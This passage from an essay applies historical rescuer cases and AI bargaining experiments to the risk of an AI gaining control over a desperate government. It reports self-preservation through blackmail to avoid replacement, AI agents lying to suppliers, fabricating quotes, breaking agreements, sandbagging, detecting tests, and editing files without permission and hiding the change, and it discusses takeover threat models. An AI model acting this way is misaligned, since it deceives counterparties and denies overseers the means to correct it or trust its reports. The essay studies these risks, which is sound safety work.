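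It also matters how much the rescuer needs the party it has rescued. Spanish rule in Mexico long depended on native labour and soldiers, and Tlaxcala could still refuse some requests. Guzmán Ortiz reports that in 1560 its council declined to send settlers to a dangerous northern frontier. It later agreed to send 400 families, although the viceroy had wanted 1,000 married men. Because they were needed, the Tlaxcalans got a better offer, which gave the settlers ten or twelve years without tribute, but they had no way to enforce it. The crown gave the settlers only two years of support and a small reduction in their labour duties.

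Whoever enforces the terms has to be independent of the party that gains by breaking them. Starr lost its case, but it could at least sue the government in the government's own courts. The Tlaxcalans had to appeal to the king, who received the tribute they wanted to stop paying. The Catalans and their employers had no judge whom both sides would obey, so they settled their quarrel by fighting.

These conditions tend to appear together. Britain's rescuer shared Britain's interests and needed it to survive, while AIG had courts, a legislature and a rescuer that didn't want to run an insurance company. Seven cases are too few to tell which condition led to better outcomes. Byzantium and Tlaxcala had the worst outcomes and the weakest outside enforcement, which fits the earlier argument about promises but doesn't prove it.

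### How far the cases apply to AI

These cases aren't a fair sample. People are more likely to remember a mercenary company that seized a duchy than one that took its wages and went home, so famous cases probably make rescue look more dangerous than it usually is. The conquistador cases have the same bias. Asked about failed attempts, Kokotajlo guessed in *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors* that perhaps six to twelve parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died. There is also a bias in the other direction, because a principal that refused a rescuer's terms and was destroyed may have left no record of them.

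The early accounts also come from people who had something to gain. Cortés was writing to an emperor whose approval he needed, because he had launched his expedition against orders. The Tlaxcalans wanted tax relief. The largest figures for the Catalans' victories, such as 18,000 Turks killed in one battle, come from Ramon Muntaner, who served in the company. Tlaxcala's painted history presents the food that Cortés received in 1520 as a generous gift, while his letter describes it as an expensive purchase.

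An AI would differ from all these rescuers in speed. Tlaxcala had about eighty years to notice what was happening, send delegations and complain, and the Central African Republic had a few years. Human rescuers need time to learn a country's language, recruit local helpers and train replacements, which gives the other side a chance to react. An AI that already runs the army's communications has done most of this before the crisis begins.

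An AI's ability to multiply may matter even more. Gibson attributed Tlaxcala's decline to settlers multiplying while the native population shrank, which took two generations. An AI with enough chips could multiply within a day. The copies might also all have the same goals, whereas the conquistadors fought one another and the Catalans quarrelled over who should lead them.

The AI in the war example is also weaker than these rescuers in that it cannot easily leave. Spain, the United States and Russia could withdraw to their own territory, and the Catalans could march away and find another employer. An AI that runs only in the government's data centre can do neither unless the government has let it place copies abroad.

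## How current AI systems bargain

The United States probably asked Britain for less in 1940 than it could have got, and people in bargaining experiments often do the same. An AI that learned to bargain from human examples might show similar restraint. Researchers have now run thousands of negotiations between AI models, and the results help to test this. In nearly all of them, the models bargain for a company or some other principal, so the results are better evidence of how hard a model presses an advantage than of what it might seek for itself.

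### Naming a price to someone who can't refuse

The clearest evidence is about hold-up, as when a printer raises its price once a publisher depends on it. In *Renegotiable Options Fail to Prevent Hold-Up Between Two Profit-Maximizing Frontier LLM Agents*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol play a buyer and a seller. The seller has a unit of equipment worth $10,000 to the buyer. The seller can spend $8,000 adapting it to the buyer's needs, which raises its value to $22,000. Nobody else has any use for the unit. Adapting it would raise the two sides' combined gain from $10,000 to $14,000.

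Once the seller has spent the $8,000, however, the buyer can offer $1,000. The seller loses $7,000 if it accepts and $8,000 if it refuses. A seller that cares only about money will therefore accept, and one that expects this won't adapt the unit.

An option contract can solve the problem. It gives the buyer the right to buy at $15,000 and no other way to get the unit. The buyer will use that right only if the seller has adapted the unit, because an unadapted one is worth only $10,000 to it. Each side then gains $7,000. But if the contract is renegotiable, the buyer can let the option lapse and offer $1,000 after all, which leaves it with $21,000 instead of $7,000. In theory, the seller is then no safer than without a contract.

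People don't quite behave this way. In an experiment published in 2011, Hoppe and Schmitz had people play the same game, in euros. Sellers adapted more often with a renegotiable option than with no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz think the price in the contract gave both sides a sense of what they were entitled to.

Yao and colleagues ran 288 games under each of five arrangements, in settings drawn from 32 kinds of business.

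| Arrangement | Human pairs in which the seller adapted | AI pairs in which the seller adapted |
|---|---|---|
| No contract | 41.5% | 0% |
| No contract, but both sides hear that $15,000 is a common price | Not tested | 0% |
| Automatic sale at $15,000 | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option at $15,000, no renegotiation | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option at $15,000, renegotiable | 67.2% | 0% |

The AI sellers adapted in all 288 games with the option that ruled out renegotiation. They adapted in none of the 864 games with a reference price, a renegotiable option or no contract at all. One Claude seller explained, "Adapting would cost 8 with no revenue gain, so I don't adapt." (The models saw the amounts in thousands.) When offered the automatic sale, every buyer refused to sign because it expected the seller to deliver the cheaper unit.

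No seller took the risk, so these games couldn't show how a buyer would treat a seller that had. Yao and colleagues therefore tested buyers separately by telling them that the seller had already adapted the unit. Every buyer offered at most $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000. When the researchers tripled all the amounts, buyers still offered at most $1,000 for a unit now worth $66,000.

A government that has sent its planners to the front and rebuilt its army around an AI is in much the same position as a seller that has already paid for the adaptation. In earlier experiments, people exploited a strong position less than theory predicts, but the buyers in these games exploited theirs almost fully. No seller refused a low offer out of pride. Sellers accepted in every game where the buyer could name a price, although the offer was usually nothing or $1,000.

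Hold-up is a famous textbook problem, so the models might have reproduced a memorized answer. To check, Yao and colleagues lowered the option price until the buyer would want even the unadapted unit. A seller that had learned only that options make adapting worthwhile would then waste money by adapting the unit, but none of the 48 sellers did. A second variation, in which adapting would secure the sale but lose money, is less informative because only nine games reached the decision, all with Claude as the seller.

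Weaker models were much worse at using their power. In another part of the study, the buyer made the investment and bargained with a simple pricing program. Opus 5.5 and Sol chose the most profitable investment in all 768 of their decisions. When OpenAI's smaller GPT-5.6 Luna could name the price, it gave up about $89,000 of a possible $137,000 on average, mostly by offering far more than the lowest price the program would have accepted. Anthropic's smaller Claude Haiku 5.5 gave up about $32,000. The comparison is rough because it includes only two small models, but it suggests that a more capable AI gets more out of the same bargaining position.

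### What changed without the profit instruction

In the main games, Yao and colleagues instructed each model to maximize its principal's profit, so the models might have bargained hard only because they were told to. The researchers repeated three of the arrangements without that instruction. They also stopped asking sellers to estimate their revenue before deciding, because the request might have nudged sellers towards the textbook calculation. Sellers still adapted in every game with the option that ruled out renegotiation and in none of the others. Buyers still offered almost nothing for an adapted unit.

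The models in this experiment bargained hard when given only a side and a list of payoffs, without being told to do so. This matters because no government would order its own AI to drive a hard bargain against it.

The models were still bargaining for somebody else, though, and stood to gain nothing themselves. The instructions named the company that each model represented, and one of the two versions still described the payoffs as profit. In the war example, the AI would have to bargain against its own principal for something it wanted. A lawyer who wins a harsh settlement for a client may not push hard over her own fee. The study therefore supports the third premise, that an AI could push the terms close to the limit if it made the final offer, but it is no evidence for the fifth, that the AI would want control.

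The game was also very simple. Both sides knew all the payoffs and met only once, whereas a government and its AI would have to guess each other's payoffs and keep working together afterward. Yao and colleagues think that renegotiable contracts could protect sellers better in longer relationships, where reputation matters. The option that protected sellers worked only because the game's rules prevented the buyer from reopening the price. A government would need someone to enforce a similar rule against the AI.

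### Longer and messier negotiations

Models have done less well when they had to find their advantage during a conversation. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues, 2026), two models negotiated ten terms of a car sale, including price, delivery date and warranty. Some models received a ranked summary of the other side's priorities. A good negotiator could use this to concede terms that mattered little to it and ask for something valuable in return.

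The models understood the summary and often mentioned the other side's priorities early on in their written reasoning. But when only the seller had this information, the seller did worse than with no information at all, and the buyer did better. Sellers tended to give buyers what they wanted without getting enough back. The final deal also depended much more on the first price either side mentioned than on what the two sides valued. Requiring the models to write down what they would give and ask for before each offer didn't make the deals more efficient.

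An AI that bargained like this might fail to exploit the cabinet's desperation even with exact information about it. However, Cosentino and colleagues tested Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-R1, two 2025 models that are well behind the best current ones, and gave neither side the right to make a final offer. Either difference could explain why these models bargained so much less aggressively than the ones in the hold-up games.

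Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, tested 13 models against a simulated opponent whose limit price, urgency and toughness the models had to infer. The leading models closed nearly every possible deal, but they differed in how much of the surplus they got and how well they judged the opponent. So an AI can be very good at reaching agreement without being equally good at exploiting the other side's urgency.

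*When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026) directly studies patience, which largely decides the split in Rubinstein's model. It reports 9,840 negotiations between nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, in which a buyer who knew the demand for a product negotiated its quantity and total price with a seller who didn't. The models agreed in 98.9% of cases, but they took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in theory. When delay was costly, the extra rounds used up between 21% and 34% of the possible gains. An AI that haggled like this while an enemy was three weeks away could lose part of its own reward.

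The instructions gave both sides numbers for how patient each of them was. These numbers accounted for 90% of the variation in the division that the experiment's design could explain, and model capability, the buyer's private information and who made the first offer accounted for the other 10%. Liang and Xu point out that a company can choose how patient its agent acts, regardless of how much delay actually hurts the company. The best choice depended on the model and on whether it was buying or selling.

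A government could similarly have an agent negotiate as if the capital were safe for another year. But the bluff would probably fail against an AI that helped write the reports from the front, because that AI, unlike the models in the experiment, could check the numbers it received.

In 19.2% of their negotiations, the weakest models agreed to contracts that lost money for one of the parties, while the strongest models never did. A cabinet that sent an older, trusted model to bargain with a newer one would therefore need to check every offer.

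Greater capability didn't always bring a larger share. When two copies of the same model negotiated, buyers got on average 40% of the gains with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's most capable model kept only 27% when it sold to models from other companies. Liang and Xu contrast this with Anthropic's Project Deal, a marketplace in which Claude models traded employees' real belongings and the more capable ones got better prices. A very capable AI could therefore bargain softly because of how its developers trained it. A government could test for this before a crisis, but the results would be misleading if the AI bargained more gently in tests than it would in a war.

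### Making a rival dependent

In the hold-up games, one side is at the other's mercy from the start. In business simulations by the testing company Andon Labs, models have created that kind of dependence themselves. Each model runs a vending machine and tries to make as much money as possible. In one version, several models compete at the same location and can email each other.

According to Futurism, Claude Opus 4.6 sold chocolate bars to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. Anthropic writes in its safety report on Claude Mythos Preview that an early version of the model turned a competitor into a dependent wholesale customer, then threatened to cut off supplies in order to dictate the competitor's prices. This is close to the sixth premise, with stock in place of military help, because the model used one deal to make its next demand harder to refuse.

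Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports a similar plan by a later model, Claude Fable 5, which wrote about locking a rival "into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain." The model also lied to a supplier, claiming that a competing distributor had quoted a lower price. In separate simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Claude Opus 4.8.

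These tactics haven't become more common with each new model. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8, released shortly before Fable 5, still joined cartels but avoided the deception and power-seeking of earlier models. The tactics didn't always lead to better results either, since Fable 5 finished behind both Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 when the three competed.

Claude Opus 5 had more success with them. Vending Times (2026) reports that it ended with the highest average balance, $11,182, after setting up as a wholesaler and breaking 11 agreements with its rivals. GPT-5.6 Sol broke two and the Chinese model Kimi broke one. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* adds that Opus 5 made up quotes from competitors when bargaining with suppliers. A government might reasonably ask whether a model with this record would keep a promise to hand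 back the army after the war.

It is hard to tell who these models were bargaining for. Their task was to make money, but those in the Mythos test were also told that all but the most profitable agents would be shut down. A model trying only to do its task and one trying only to stay in operation would have had the same reason to pressure a rival.

The models may also have behaved worse because they knew that nobody would get hurt. Fable 5 reasoned at one point that it could skip a payment because the customers were part of a simulation.

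### Offering a model something for itself

Experiments that offer a model a reward of its own come closer to the fifth premise, but very few exist. In the best known, Greenblatt and Fish tested what would stop Claude 3 Opus from lying to them. Offering it money worked no better than letting it take its objections to a person.

If the model had mainly wanted resources, the money should have helped. It might have cared more about the tasks it objected to, or it might have followed the most cooperative path available. Either way, this is some evidence against the idea that any AI with leverage would ask for power. The evidence is weak because Claude 3 Opus dates from 2024, had no real leverage over the people making the offer, and was never offered control.

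Some anecdotes also describe what models choose when given a free choice. The magazine Transformer reports that Claude tends to draw fractals when given computing time to spend freely. When the magazine's reporter asked Claude Opus 4.8 what it would want from a deal, it ranked credibility with humans above tangible rewards, but said it couldn't tell whether this reflected anything real. If credibility were all an AI wanted, the principal would give up little in exchange for rescue. But an AI that planned to take over the country would have good reason to give the same modest answer.

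Deal experiments also have a selection problem. Salib points out that an AI that reveals its misaligned goals gives its developers a reason to modify it or keep it out of use. The models with the most to hide therefore have the most reason to refuse an offer, so a high acceptance rate may come mostly from models that had little to bargain with.

### Blackmail to avoid replacement

The best-known case of models using leverage for themselves comes from a fictional scenario that Anthropic published in 2025. In it, Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it and was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

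Fortune (2025) reports blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. Continuing to run against the wishes of the people in charge is a form of control, and the models used threats rather than offers to try to get it.

According to Fortune, Anthropic also gave the models a chance to kill a company executive by cancelling an emergency alert, in a setup it called "extremely contrived". Anthropic tested 16 models, and Willison quotes its finding that models from every developer sometimes resorted to blackmail or leaks when that was the only way to avoid replacement or reach their goals. The blackmail rates show that 2025 models could recognize leverage over a person and use it to protect themselves. They don't measure how often a model would look for leverage in ordinary work, because the scenario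 gave the models a secret to use and no better alternative.

According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, Anthropic says that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in the same test. The company blames the earlier blackmail on internet text that portrays AI as evil and bent on self-preservation.

How well the improvement carries over to new situations depends on how the developers achieved it. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* explains that training on invented situations similar to the test brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero. But in situations very different from its training, Sonnet 4.5 still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models. Anthropic later got the same improvement on the test from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which the AI gives advice about hard choices instead of facing them itself. This improvement is more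 likely to carry over because the training is so different from the test. A collapsing government begging an AI for help would be a very new situation.

In 2026, Anthropic followed up the blackmail research with a wider range of simulated workplaces. It found agents that altered records, hid a change to some code, mislabelled a transcript or coached a person to act for them. These agents gave no warning that there was a problem, whereas an officer who receives a threat at least knows that there is one.

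### Whether an AI would ask at all

No study published in 2026 appears to have let a model bargain with its own principal for more autonomy or computing power. The closest may be *Seeing the Forest for the Trees* (2026), in which models debated whether an AI facing termination should resist. One model argued that an AI that thinks the decision is a mistake should openly make its case to its operators, and that an AI that obeys only orders it agrees with is uncontrollable. Developers would hope for that answer, but the model gave up nothing by arguing for it.

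A direct test wouldn't be hard to design. Researchers could give a model a task that matters a great deal to its principal, let it request changes to its working conditions, and vary how bad failure would be. If the model asked for more as the principal became more desperate, and asked for things that didn't help with the task, it would be using its leverage.

An AI can also use leverage without asking for anything, by doing worse work until people relax the rules. Anthropic looked for deliberate underperformance in a sample of 1,000 transcripts from tests of Mythos Preview's dangerous capabilities. It reviewed the 20 most suspicious and found one possible case, in which the model had obtained the correct answers and submitted a less accurate version to avoid being suspected of cheating, not to get better terms.

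The check was light, and models can often distinguish tests from real use. When Anthropic's outside testers mixed real work with imitations, Mythos Preview identified the real work with 78% accuracy. An AI that planned to hold back effort in a real emergency could therefore pass such a check.

The *Claude Mythos Preview System Card* describes rare incidents in which the model took reckless measures to finish a difficult task. The law firm Nelson Mullins (2026) summarizes one in which the model edited files without permission and then hid the change. The model did not bargain for permission, which suggests that an AI that could take the control it wanted might never ask a government for it.
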